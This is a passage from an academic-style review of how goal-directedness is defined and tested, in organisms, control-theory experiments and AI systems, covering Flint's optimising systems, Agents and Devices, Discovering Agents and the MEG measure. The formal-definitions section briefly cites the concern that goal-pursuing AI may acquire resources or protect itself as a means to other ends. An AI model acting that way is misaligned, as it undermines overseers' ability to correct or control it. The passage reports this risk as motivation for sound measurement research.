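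Self-maintenance also can't easily account for every goal an organism has. Hill and colleagues give self-sacrifice as an example, though they add that one could appeal to the survival of the colony. McShea and Babcock similarly say that embryos and human intentions aim at something new as well as at survival.

### A difference in degree

McShea and Babcock agree that organisms maintain themselves but deny that this distinguishes goal-directed systems from everything else. They count a hurricane as goal-directed even though it lacks closure, since it depends on warm air that it did not produce. A sunflower follows light from far outside itself. They compare simple and complex teleological systems to a tent and a modern house. Both keep out the rain and give privacy, but the house also has rooms, with dressers in the rooms and drawers in the dressers.

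They also challenge anyone who confines teleology to living things to explain why it should have appeared exactly when life did, between 3.5 and 4 billion years ago. An organisational theorist can reply that having goals and living both consist in maintaining oneself, so it is no coincidence that they began together. This reply depends on accepting a definition of having goals, as does the claim that a hurricane has them. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but deny that this gives their norms the same source.

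The two sides are closer than the argument about hurricanes suggests. López-Díaz and Gershenson think agency comes in degrees, and they allow that a non-living system could have it if it regenerated its own parts and could anticipate its needs. They also discuss xenobots, small robots built from living cells. A xenobot might perform a task well and still score low on closure if its builders had imposed the links between its sensing and its movement. The disagreement is largely about which differences in degree matter. A thermostat may hold one quantity as steady as a cell does, but it doesn't maintain itself.

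### Whether training can supply a goal

Programmers write all of a scripted car's responses. In machine learning, they choose how to train the system, and the training shapes its responses. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that such machines normally still learn within a range of variables and goals that their designers have set. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin is more willing to call such systems agents, but only if they have had the right kind of training.

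Butlin compares supervised learning with reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a system receives inputs together with the correct outputs, and training brings its outputs closer to the correct ones. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives rewards, and training favours actions that lead to more total reward over a series of steps. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each observation or history.

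Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which Butlin says is enough to satisfy the philosopher Fred Dretske's conditions for agency. But Butlin thinks only reinforcement learning produces agents, because only it is sensitive to an output's value as a means to later results. A supervised system's label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, whereas a car that learns to steer by trial and reward can learn to exploit the way each turn of the wheel changes what its camera will show.

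Unlike the entries in a handwritten observation table, those in a learned one are there because similar actions led to good results for that system in the past. This history does not satisfy the organisational theorists, since designers chose the reward and the car's upkeep need not depend on earning it.

Butlin's distinction can also separate systems that behave identically. Suppose one car learns by supervised learning from a human driver's steering, including many recoveries from the edge of the lane, and another learns by reward. If both end up with the same table, both will steer back after the same pothole, but on Butlin's view only the second is an agent. An account based on error-correction has to treat the two alike, which seems right when the question is whether their behaviour is directed at staying in the lane. Their training may still be a useful clue to what each would do in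 untested conditions, but only experiments on trained policies can establish this.

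## Experiments that separate corrected from fixed behaviour

A greylag goose retrieves an egg by reaching over it and drawing it towards the nest with the back of her bill. In 1938 the ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported that if the egg slips away or an experimenter removes it, she completes the movement exactly as if the egg were still there (cited in Marken, 2014, *Doing Research on Purpose*). They called this a fixed action pattern, a movement that runs its course once something has set it off.

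Marken, a psychologist who applies control theory to behaviour, thinks the goose may instead be correcting an error. She can't see the egg while rolling it and can only feel it pressing on her bill. If she is trying to keep that pressure steady, she will keep pulling when it vanishes, because pulling normally restores it. He compares her to a person using a mouse to keep a cursor on a target when the computer secretly disconnects the mouse. For a while, the person's hand keeps making movements that would have worked if the mouse were still connected.

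Removing the egg can't decide between these explanations, because it also removes the goose's means of correcting anything. A better experiment would be to press something against her bill after removing the egg. This should make no difference if she is following a fixed programme, but if she is controlling the pressure, she should ease off once it is back to normal. Marken's explanation also needs something that directs her towards the nest, since a goose who cared only about pressure could get it by pushing the egg against a stone.

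A disturbance is informative only if it leaves the system some way of coping with it. In an example William James gave in 1890, which Marken retells, iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. If a card is placed in front of the magnet, the filings stop at the card, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he looks for a way round it.

### Disturbing a hand movement

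Marken has applied this idea to people using simple computer tasks. In one, a person moves a mouse to hold a cursor on a target while the computer pushes the cursor at random. The person sees the cursor but not the pushes. In a typical one-minute run, the cursor strayed from the target by about 1 per cent of its possible range, and the mouse movements were almost a mirror image of the pushes.

Marken fitted two models to these movements. In the first, the cursor's position causes the hand to move, but the model leaves out the hand's effect on the cursor. This model explained 5 per cent of the variation in the mouse's position, or 12 per cent if he allowed for a delay of 0.6 seconds. The second model included the whole loop and explained 99 per cent.

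The close fit indicated by the second figure shows that the person was correcting errors, but it provides little evidence about how. Anyone who holds the cursor nearly still must move the mouse in nearly the opposite way to the pushes, so any model that is good at the task will make similar movements.

In another of his tasks, the cursor changes between blue and yellow at random times, and the person has to move it as quickly as possible to an upper target when it is blue and a lower one when it is yellow. This task is more revealing because it seems at first to involve no correction. The movement could easily be a fixed response to the colour, like a knee jerk. Without any pushes, a model in which the colour alone triggers the movement explained 91 per cent of the variation in the mouse's position, and so did a model that compares the cursor's position with the target.

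Marken then repeated the task with the computer pushing the cursor. The colour model now explained only 47 per cent, while the model that corrects the cursor's position explained 87 per cent. The person had apparently been ready to correct errors all along, but the undisturbed runs did not show this.

The colour model was bound to do badly because it doesn't take the cursor's position into account. The result rules out a fixed movement for each colour, but not every alternative to Marken's theory, since a more elaborate causal model could include the cursor's position. One task with a mouse also can't establish Marken's much broader claim that all behaviour is closed-loop all the time. A person watching a cursor has time to correct a movement, but a snake striking at a frog probably doesn't.

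### The test for a controlled variable

These experiments are versions of the test for the controlled variable, a general procedure from the control theory that the engineer William Powers developed for living things. In Marken's description, the experimenter first guesses which quantity the system is controlling and works out how much a disturbance would change that quantity if nothing were controlling it. The experimenter then applies the disturbance and measures the actual change. If the quantity changes as much as expected, the guess was wrong. If it hardly changes under any of the disturbances tried, the system is probably controlling it.

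This test succeeds when a disturbance has almost no effect, whereas in most experiments psychologists look for an effect, such as a change in behaviour when they change the lighting.

Suppose the computer's pushes on a cursor have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 100, and a person's response cancels 90 per cent of every push. Each response opposes the push acting at the time, so only a tenth of the push remains, and the cursor's position has a variance of 0.1² × 100 = 1. The responses have a variance of 0.9² × 100 = 81. If they were independent of the pushes, the two variances would add, and the cursor's position would have a variance of 100 + 81 = 181.

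| What the hand does | Variance expected if push and hand are independent | Variance observed |
|---|---|---|
| Stays still | 100 | 100 |
| Moves about with no relation to the pushes | 181 | 181 |
| Cancels 90 per cent of each push | 181 | 1 |
| Adds 90 per cent to each push | 181 | 361 |

The hand moves equally widely in the last three rows, which differ only in how its movements relate to the pushes. The expected figure of 181 makes sense only if the independence condition holds.

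Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, explains how much of a disturbance a control system will cancel. In the simplest case, the cursor's distance from the target, i, is the sum of the push d and the hand's contribution o. The hand moves against the error with a strength G, so

i = o + d

o = −Gi

and therefore i = d/(1 + G). G is the size of what Powers calls the loop gain, the combined strength of all the links round the loop. A G of 9 leaves a tenth of the push, as in the example. In Powers's experiments, people used a control stick to steer a bar of light on a screen, and the gain was typically at least 30. That leaves 1/31 of each push, or about 3 per cent. A push with a variance of 100 would then give the bar a variance of only about 0.1.

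Low variance does not prove control. If somebody pushes gently against a heavy crate, friction cancels the whole push, so the crate seems to outperform the people with the control stick. The experimenter must therefore estimate how far the object would move if nothing were controlling it, and a crate wouldn't move at all. The ball in a gutter is a harder case, because it resists a side wind if we treat the slope as part of the system, but moves exactly as far as we would expect if we treat the slope as part of its surroundings.

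Interfering with the senses can help separate corrected from fixed behaviour. If somebody covers the screen, the person with the mouse can no longer cancel the pushes, while the crate and the ball resist as well as before. This test could miss control systems whose senses are hard to find or block, but it would exclude much that only looks like control.

### Responses that match the surroundings

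A system that controls something well can also mislead an investigator who studies only its responses. Suppose a mouse moves the cursor half a centimetre for every centimetre of hand movement. To cancel a one-centimetre push on the cursor, the person has to move their hand two centimetres. A plot of hand movements against pushes will show a straight line with a slope of two. That slope reflects the mouse's setting, though the investigator may think it describes the person's nervous system. If somebody changed the setting so that the cursor moved as far as the hand, the slope would soon fall to one, although the person had not changed.

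Powers calls this the behavioural illusion. His example is a bird whose eyes don't move in its head, so it turns its whole head to follow an insect. The angle of the head matches the angle of the insect very precisely. This precision comes from geometry, since one degree of head movement cancels the effect of one degree of insect movement, whatever the bird's muscles and nerves are like, provided the loop is strong enough. The bird's nervous system can't achieve perfect tracking by converting the movement of the insect's image across the retina into a turn of exactly the right size, because if the tracking is perfect, the image doesn't move.

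Real tracking leaves small errors, and the bird must be using them or predicting the insect's path. But Powers is right that a regular relation between stimulus and response may reveal very little about the animal. The more exactly a response matches a disturbance, the more it may look to an experimenter like a fixed, automatic reaction, although error-correction would produce the same match.

### Which quantity the system controls

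Marken has also used the test to find a person's goal among several candidates. In his demonstration, the mouse moves three figures around a screen, but the computer adds a different random disturbance to each. A person picks one figure without saying which and steers it along any path. The program then has to identify which one the person chose.

The program identifies the figure a person has chosen to steer by finding the one whose position is least correlated with its own disturbance. Suppose the intended path and the three disturbances all vary equally and independently, and the person steers perfectly. The hand then cancels the chosen figure's disturbance completely, so the correlation between that figure's position and its disturbance is zero, compared with about 0.58 for each of the other figures, whose disturbances are not cancelled. Real people steer less well, so the program works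 best after they have practised.

Human observers who only watched the screen did much worse. Marken steered the figures himself, and six observers each tried to identify the chosen one in twenty trials. Four did no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time, and two were right in about 65 per cent of trials. Six people are a small sample, and Marken steered along shapeless paths so that the chosen figure would not stand out. But the program had a record of the disturbances, which the observers couldn't see, and testing more observers would not have removed that advantage.

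Researchers have used the same approach to study how people and dogs catch things. A fielder chasing a ball might be trying to keep the ball's image moving along a straight line, cancel the image's acceleration, or hold its velocity steady. On an ordinary throw, these strategies can lead the fielder to much the same place. Marken reports that Dennis Shaffer and colleagues tested the straight-line theory in 2004 by having dogs chase Frisbees. A Frisbee flies so irregularly that its image would trace a bent path unless the dog acted to straighten it. Video taken during the catches showed bent paths, so the dogs were not controlling straightness.

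In a later study, people chased toy helicopters that flew in very irregular paths. A model that controls the image's velocity explained 93 per cent of the variation in the pursuers' movements, compared with 75 per cent for a model that controls its acceleration. This favours the velocity theory, although Marken says it needs further tests with different disturbances.

We would ordinarily say that the dog's goal is to get the Frisbee, not to control any of these quantities. Keeping an image steady is how it gets there. The test can therefore correctly identify what an animal controls from moment to moment without showing why the animal controls it.

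One negative result doesn't show that an animal has no goal. As Marken notes, people control many things at once and adjust some of their targets for the sake of others. Suppose an experimenter thinks a man wants a close relationship with a colleague, but when she becomes cold towards him, he does nothing. He may not care how close they are, or he may want to keep her at a distance, in which case her coldness leaves him nothing to correct. If she became warmer and he backed away, that would support the second explanation. An experimenter should therefore test disturbances in more than one direction.

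### Control blindness

People readily attribute goals to things that move, but they may be poor at identifying the right goal. Willett, Marken and colleagues tested this in *Control blindness* (2017) with a video in which two people hold pens in the opposite ends of a knotted pair of rubber bands and move them over a whiteboard. The person on the right moves freely, while the person on the left has been told to keep the knot over a dot in the middle of the board.

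Both pens pull on the knot, so the person on the left has to make movements roughly equal and opposite to those of the person on the right. These movements make the left pen draw a shape that looks a little like two boxing kangaroos. Viewers watched the video for 32 seconds and then said what they thought the person had been instructed to do.

None of the hundred or so visitors to a university's open days gave the right answer. In an online version that mentioned the knot, 26 of the 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before got it right. Many of the others thought the person had to draw something, such as a horse or a map of Crete, or had to copy the other person or do the opposite. Most people in both groups found the right answer very believable when the researchers told them.

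Willett and colleagues then told 40 people to watch the knot and 39 to watch the pen. Five of the first group and four of the second gave the right answer. The researchers conclude that this "control blindness" is probably not due to inattention, but the evidence for this is weak. On a scale from 0 (none of the time) to 10 (all of the time), people in the first group rated their time watching the knot at 4.8 on average and the pen at 4.3. The instruction had shifted their attention, but they had not watched the knot very steadily. The experiment was also too small to exclude a moderate benefit.

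The answer "Do the opposite of the other person" is wrong, even though it correctly describes the pen's movements. To show that the mirroring need not be intended, Willett and colleagues built a model whose only input is the knot's position relative to the dot. It has no information about the other person's pen and no picture to draw, but it still explained 97 per cent of the variation in the person's movements and drew the kangaroos.

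This shows that keeping the knot in place is enough to produce the mirroring. It doesn't rule out that the person was trying to mirror the other pen, because a model built to do that would have moved in almost the same way. We know the person's goal mainly from the instructions. Somebody who hadn't seen them could test for it by tying a thread to the knot and pulling it sideways, which the people watching the video couldn't do. A person who wanted to keep the knot on the dot would pull against the thread, but one who wanted to mirror the other pen would carry on as before.

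The model fitted best when its target was slightly to one side of the dot, a detail the instructions left out. Its typical error there was 3 per cent of the possible range, compared with 7 per cent when the target was exactly on the dot. Willett and colleagues explain that the person was looking at the board from an angle, so the knot appeared to be over the dot when it was slightly to one side. This supports the view that a control system controls what it senses. The person kept the knot where it looked right, although measurements of its position on the board would have shown a constant error.

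### Measuring the strength of a tendency

Once an experimenter knows the goal, they can ask how strongly the system tends towards it. Lee and McShea's formula for persistence corrects for R, the share of good moves that random movement would produce. They use a grid where something moves only between neighbouring points to show how much R can vary with the surroundings.

| Position on the grid | Moves that lead closer to the goal | R | Persistence if half of all moves are good |
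|---|---|---|---|
| In open space, directly in line with the goal | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| At the edge, directly in line with the goal | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| In open space, diagonally across from the goal | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| In a corner, diagonally across from the goal | 2 of 2 | 1 | Undefined |

The same record of good and bad moves can therefore show a clear tendency towards the goal in one place and none in another. Lee and McShea calculated an average R for each distance in the experiment where a person searched for a hidden heat source with one fingertip. At three to four grid units from the source, 85 of 120 moves were good (0.708) and R was 0.442, so persistence was (0.708 − 0.442)/(1 − 0.442), or about 0.48. One unit further out, persistence fell to 0.24. This drop came at about the distance where the person usually began to feel the warmth.

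Persistence stayed above zero even where there was no warmth to feel, ranging from 0.09 to 0.26 between 5 and 12 units from the source. Lee and McShea think this is partly because the person could see the edge of the plate and tended to turn back towards unexplored parts of it. Random movement would not do this, so R was too low and the persistence scores were too high. But the person was still goal-directed in one sense, because avoiding places already covered serves the goal of finding the heat, even when no signal from the heat guides the search. The measure combines this kind of search with the tendency to follow the warmth.

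The figures for the greatest distances are hardly worth interpreting. At 16 to 17 units the person made only two moves, both good, for a perfect persistence score of 1. At 13 to 14 units, four of ten moves were good, for a score of −0.24. Lee and McShea attribute the negative score to the small sample, and say that a high score based on so few moves is probably misleading too.

Lee and McShea's measure does not require anybody to disturb the system. They treat every position as one that a disturbance might have put it in, and check whether its next move leads towards the goal. This makes the measure easy to use on recordings of animals, but the score alone can't separate correction from a steady push. A dead bacterium that a current carried towards food would move closer every time and, with R at one half, would get a perfect score. Lee and McShea do say that R has to include outside forces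 and boundaries, so the current should raise R to 1 and leave the score undefined, but the experimenter can make that adjustment only if they know about the current.

Lee and McShea, by contrast, do not correct their measure of plasticity for chance. They compare a system's path with a straight path rather than a random one, because the lengths of random paths vary too much to have a stable relation to the starting distance.

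Only bacteria that crossed the finishing line while the camera was following them contributed to the plasticity scores. Lee and McShea acknowledge that this favoured short paths, but they see no reason to expect a systematic error in the slope of path length against starting distance. There may be one, though, because among the bacteria that started far away, those that wandered most were the least likely to finish in time. Leaving them out would make the slope too shallow and the plasticity too high.

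The measures have other limits besides lacking a threshold for goal-directedness. Lee and McShea say that an investigator must already know where the goal is, so the measures can't be used to discover it. They also work only for goals that attract, which excludes a rabbit running away from a fox. Desires and thoughts that nobody can observe are hard to measure this way too. And the result is meaningless if the system or its surroundings change greatly during a run. This matters for animals that learn, because a rat that finds a shortcut halfway through an experiment has become a different system by the end.

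Neither measure depends on whether reaching the goal benefits the system. The *E. coli* corrected their course towards a chemical that attracts them but that they can't digest.

### When the outcome loses its value

In the early 1930s the psychologist Edward Tolman noticed that a rat that had learned to run through a maze to a box of food would also swim there if the maze was flooded. As Marken explains, this suggests that the rat had learned more than a series of leg movements, since it could reach the same place by quite different ones. But a rat might adapt its movements in this way and still go to the box out of habit, regardless of what was in it.

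A simple feeding experiment brings the outcome into the picture. Suppose a rat gets one pellet of food for every n presses of a lever. Powers treats it as a control system that keeps its supply of food at a preferred rate f. It then has to press at a rate of nf. If the experimenter also drops free pellets into the dish at a rate d, the rat needs fewer presses:

pressing rate = n(f − d)

If each pellet takes ten presses and the rat's preferred rate is two pellets a minute, it should press 20 times a minute. If the experimenter adds one free pellet every two minutes, this should fall to 15. If the free pellets arrive at two a minute, the rat should stop pressing. And if the lever requires 20 presses per pellet, with no free food, the rat should press 40 times a minute.

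Powers says these predictions match experimental results, both when experimenters demand more presses and when they give free food. The formula has limits, since a rat can press only so fast, and Powers notes that extreme demands would disturb the system. But a fixed habit of pressing 20 times a minute would not produce this pattern, so the rat seems to be adjusting its work to the food it is getting.

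That is evidence of error-correction, but it doesn't show whether the rat presses because of what the lever produces. A hungry animal might press more simply because it is more active. Researchers who study animal learning often use "goal-directed" in a narrower sense that excludes this kind of pressing. They call an action goal-directed if it depends on both the value of its outcome and the fact that it causes that outcome, and a habit if it continues regardless of these.

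Outcome devaluation tests for the first kind of dependence by making the outcome less valuable. Once a rat has learned to press a lever for a certain food, the experimenter makes the food unpleasant, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats some away from the lever. If the rat presses for the sake of the food, it should now press less than a rat whose food is still good, but if it presses out of habit, it should press about as much.

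The lever must deliver no food during this test. Otherwise the rat could press, get a pellet it now dislikes, and learn only then to stop, which would not show that it had been pressing to get this food. Without food, both rats will gradually stop pressing, so the experimenter has to compare them with each other. It also helps to offer both rats the food afterwards. If the rat that kept pressing eats the devalued pellets eagerly, the devaluation has failed, and its pressing is not evidence of habit.

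Contingency degradation tests the second kind of dependence by breaking the connection between the action and its outcome. Suppose a rat's press has a one in ten chance of producing a pellet, and pellets never arrive without a press. The experimenter then starts delivering pellets with the same probability in moments when the rat does not press. The food is as good as before, but pressing no longer affects how much arrives. A rat sensitive to this change should press less.

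However, it might also press less because it is getting more to eat, as it would on Powers's account. To test this, the experimenter can give other rats the same number of free pellets of a different food. These rats get as much extra to eat, but they still have to press for the food from the lever. If they press more than the first group, the extra food alone can't explain why the first group pressed less.

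Devaluation tests whether a change in the food's value changes the target that drives a rat's pressing, which error-correction alone does not require. In terms of control theory, making the food unpleasant should lower the preferred rate f. With no food arriving, a simple controller whose f was still two pellets a minute would have a large error and press hard, while one whose f had dropped to zero would have no error and would not press. A thermostat corrects errors but has no connection between the value of warmth and its target, so it will keep heating an empty house even though nobody benefits.

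A habit can also involve plenty of error-correction. If a box blocks the way to the lever, a rat may climb over it, press the lever, and then leave the food uneaten. The rat has failed the devaluation test, but its walk was still directed at reaching the lever.

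## Formal definitions of goal-directedness for AI systems

Researchers have tried to define goal-directedness precisely enough to test software for it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that this matters in practice because a system that pursues goals competently may behave badly in conditions its designers didn't foresee, and may acquire resources or protect itself as a means to some other end. Four proposals published between 2018 and 2024 classify even simple cases differently, such as a thermostat and a device that follows a fixed script.

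### Returning to a target

In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint defined an optimising system as a part of the universe that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations" (quoted in Kenton et al.). It does so from any configuration in a wider set, called the basin of attraction, and must keep heading for the target set if disturbed on the way. The definition covers the whole physical system, so it does not require deciding which part is the agent. To apply it, an investigator has to list the configurations the system could be in, choose a target set, and find out what the system does from each starting point.

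One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly changes x in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². With a step size of 0.05, each new guess is

x − 0.2x(x² − 2)

From a first guess of 1, the program moves to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413, approaching the true value of about 1.414. If somebody changes the second of these guesses to 1.6, the next three are 1.421, 1.415 and 1.414. The basin doesn't include every possible guess, because a guess of −1 would lead the program to −1.414 instead.

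A script that listed the original changes (add 0.2, add 0.134, and so on) would not recover, and after the same interference it would end at about 1.68. But a script that wrote 1.414 into the memory at every step would recover from any interference. It would not use the current guess, so the deviation would not cause its action. Flint's definition therefore requires only recovery during a run, which is a slightly weaker condition than error-correction.

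A thermostat and its room together pass Flint's test, because the room returns to 20 degrees from a wide range of temperatures. The scripted car fails because a pothole permanently knocks it off course. The ball in a bowl also passes, as Flint accepts. He thinks optimisation comes in degrees, and that adding a robot to lift the ball over barriers would make the system more robust. Even the ratcheted carriage passes weakly, because it reaches the buffer from every notch.

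*Defining optimization*, an undated online guide, says the trouble with such cases is that people are interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive, and a very simple system with an attractor is neither. Flint's second measure, retargetability, helps here. A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change would give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Turning a thermostat's dial does this, but no tiny change to a valley will make a ball roll to a quite different place. Kenton and colleagues doubt that retargetability can identify the agent within a system, because changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up.

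Choosing the target set can be difficult in practice. For the simulated creatures in Lenia, Cool and colleagues recorded 5,400 snapshots of each kind of creature while it was undisturbed. They reduced each snapshot to a sorted list of its active cells' values, worked out a typical list, and measured how far the most unusual snapshot was from it. They counted a disturbed creature as recovered once its average distance from the typical list over five successive steps fell below that maximum. The method reliably separates living creatures from dead or exploded ones, but a sorted list leaves out the cells' positions, so a scrambled creature with the same values would also count as recovered.

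Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, apply a similar idea to both organisms and AI. They treat a goal as a target position in a space of possible states, and a system as competent if it can reach that position from diverse starting points by actively reducing its deviation. One of their examples is a flatworm whose head degenerates in water containing barium, which flatworms don't encounter in the wild. The worm then grows a new head that tolerates barium. Hartl and colleagues also describe large language models as navigating a space of language. That description alone doesn't specify a target position or a way to measure distance from it, and both are needed to test whether a model returns to its goal after being pushed off course.

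### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting what a system will do. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps us to predict it. A device description states which output follows from which inputs. An agent description states a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both kinds of description are equally probable at the start, Bayes' rule gives

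P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a set of possible goals, and D is their probability averaged over a set of possible devices. The investigator needs a record of inputs and outputs, both sets, and a model of the surroundings.

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices respond only to what is in the next cell and to their own last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) deterministic devices. Their agents head for one of the balloons and make mistakes some proportion of the time.

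When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable on the agent description as on the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves were hundreds of millions of times as probable on the device description. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, by a factor of nearly 100,000, because the balloon was so hard to reach by accident. Another triangle seemed to change goals halfway, and it looked like an agent rather than a device only once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals.

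However, the experimenter supplied the triangle's moves, so the triangle that went straight to the balloon was in effect following a script. It would have made the same moves if somebody had shifted the balloon. The method can detect a script if the record includes such a change, but it doesn't require the record to include one. Kenton and colleagues make a related objection with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. A method that considers only actual behaviour could mistake the rock for an agent that wants to stop the water.

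Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple, so neither description has much advantage. The network that chose moves for the Go-playing program AlphaGo is a clearer case of an agent. Describing it as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, but its goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words. It could play well just by responding to the board, without searching ahead. A purely reactive system can therefore count as an agent, which agrees with the earlier conclusion that a car using a complete observation table can be goal-directed.

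A less satisfactory feature is that the verdict on a thermostat depends on how complicated its circuit is. A thermostat with an unnecessarily complicated circuit would be harder to describe as a device, and so would look more like an agent, even if it regulated the temperature no better. The verdict also depends on the observer's starting assumptions, and Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective. One standard choice gives a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). This limits how strongly the agent description can be favoured, because any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a program that computes the best action for its goal. If that program takes 50 bits, the odds in favour of the agent description can never exceed about 2⁵⁰ to 1, however much behaviour the observer records.

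### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, so they don't rely on the record alone. A company would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them, but the rock would not change if the pipe became wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

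0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. Now the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right only a tenth of the time, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. Either change makes left the better choice. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to left passes the test.

The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it on the squares repeatedly. If the change affects every trial, the mouse can learn from earlier trials and adapt. The experimenter learns nothing about agency from changing just one trial after learning has finished, because even a good learner will act on what it learned before.

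The test can also distinguish an end from a means. If the mouse stops adapting to the slipperiness of the ice once the experimenter makes its position irrelevant to getting cheese, it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese. The full procedure requires a list of variables and a way of changing how each depends on the others. The changes must also be large enough to alter the best choice. If the chance of cheese on the right fell only from 0.9 to 0.8, going right would still be best, with a success rate of 65 per cent, and a good agent would behave as before.

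Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat by imagining that somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on, and the room gets colder still. The thermostat doesn't change its rule, so on this account it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

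The test does not distinguish a thermostat, which corrects the temperature all day, from a heating timer, which never does. Both fail by themselves and pass if we include an owner who would have set them differently. Including the creator also makes the class of goal-directed systems very wide, since a rock passes if a plumber chose it to fit a pipe.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises a different problem with *Discovering Agents*, with which it shares two authors. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* requires someone to label some variables as mechanisms, such as the rule that governs where the cheese appears, and others as ordinary events, such as where the cheese is today. The definition doesn't determine which labels are correct, so the same mouse can count as an agent under one labelling and not under another.

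### How well a goal predicts decisions

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it is trying to bring that outcome about. An investigator specifies the decisions, the information available for each, and a utility function, which gives a value to every outcome.

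To avoid assuming that the system is perfect, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, because that policy assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its success. When there is one decision, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

Here s is what the system observes, d is an option, U(d, s) is the option's expected utility, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β measures how strongly the policy favours good options. It chooses at random when β is 0, and it approaches perfect choice as β grows. The score is then

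MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of options, E is the average over the decisions the system actually makes, and the logarithms are natural. Subtracting log(1/n) removes the success that pure guessing would have. With more than one decision, the scores add up.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. It can see the cheese, and it moves once, either left or right. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. In the first version of the corridor, the cheese is always on the right, so a mouse that follows the rule "go right" always makes the same move as one that follows "go to the cheese". With a very large β, the predicted probability of this move is close to 1, and its logarithm is close to 0. Both mice therefore score 0 − log(1/2), which is log 2, or about 0.69.

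In the second version, the cheese is equally likely to be at either end. The mouse that goes to the cheese is as predictable as before and still scores log 2, the figure that MacDermott and colleagues give for the best policy in this example. The mouse that always goes right is not. If the model predicts a move towards the cheese with probability p, it is right about this mouse half the time, so its average log probability is

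½ log p + ½ log(1 − p)

This is highest when p is one half, where it equals log(1/2). The score is therefore 0, so assuming that the mouse wants the cheese predicts its behaviour no better than tossing a coin.

The same calculation covers corridors between these extremes.

| How often the cheese is on the right | Score for "go right" | Score for "go to the cheese" |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 | 0.69 |
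| 90 per cent of runs | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 75 per cent of runs | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 50 per cent of runs | 0 | 0.69 |

"Go right" is a fixed script, and its score falls only because its environment varies more. A high score in a corridor that never changes is therefore poor evidence of goal-directedness, for the same reason that a log of undisturbed successes is. The mouse that goes to the cheese doesn't correct errors either, because it looks once and moves once, like the snake that strikes at a frog.

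The calculation for a thermostat is similar. If the room is too cold at half of its readings and too warm at the other half, and switching the heating on is right only when the room is too cold, the thermostat scores log 2 for each reading. A heater that is always on scores 0. If a cooler replaced the heater, the thermostat would make the wrong choice at every reading but still score log 2, because β can be negative, which gives a system that always defeats a goal a high score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such systems a negative score instead, which seems much closer to what people mean by goal-directedness.

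They also ran the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff and wind sometimes pushes it a square too far. Here a good policy does have to cope with disturbances. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square long, 21.4 at two squares, 16.8 at three and 18.9 at four. It makes sense that scores generally fall as the goal gets longer, because success is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming at the goal when more policies succeed.

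When MacDermott and colleagues instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted it better. But the search is imperfect. For the single square it found a score of 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the true reward, so they describe the result of such a search as a lower bound.

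A system's MEG score can change completely with the choice of outcomes. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score if the outcome is its own actions, even if it only follows a script. MacDermott and colleagues remark that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative. Conversely, a highly goal-directed system may get a low score if the investigator doesn't think of its real goal. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that whenever a decision affects an outcome only through some intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for that step as for the outcome. MEG thus can't show that the mouse goes to the end of the corridor for the sake of the cheese, whereas the test in *Discovering Agents* could, by cutting the link between reaching the end and getting the cheese.

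### Adaptation in training and correction in use

| Proposal | What it examines | Thermostat | Fixed script |
|---|---|---|---|
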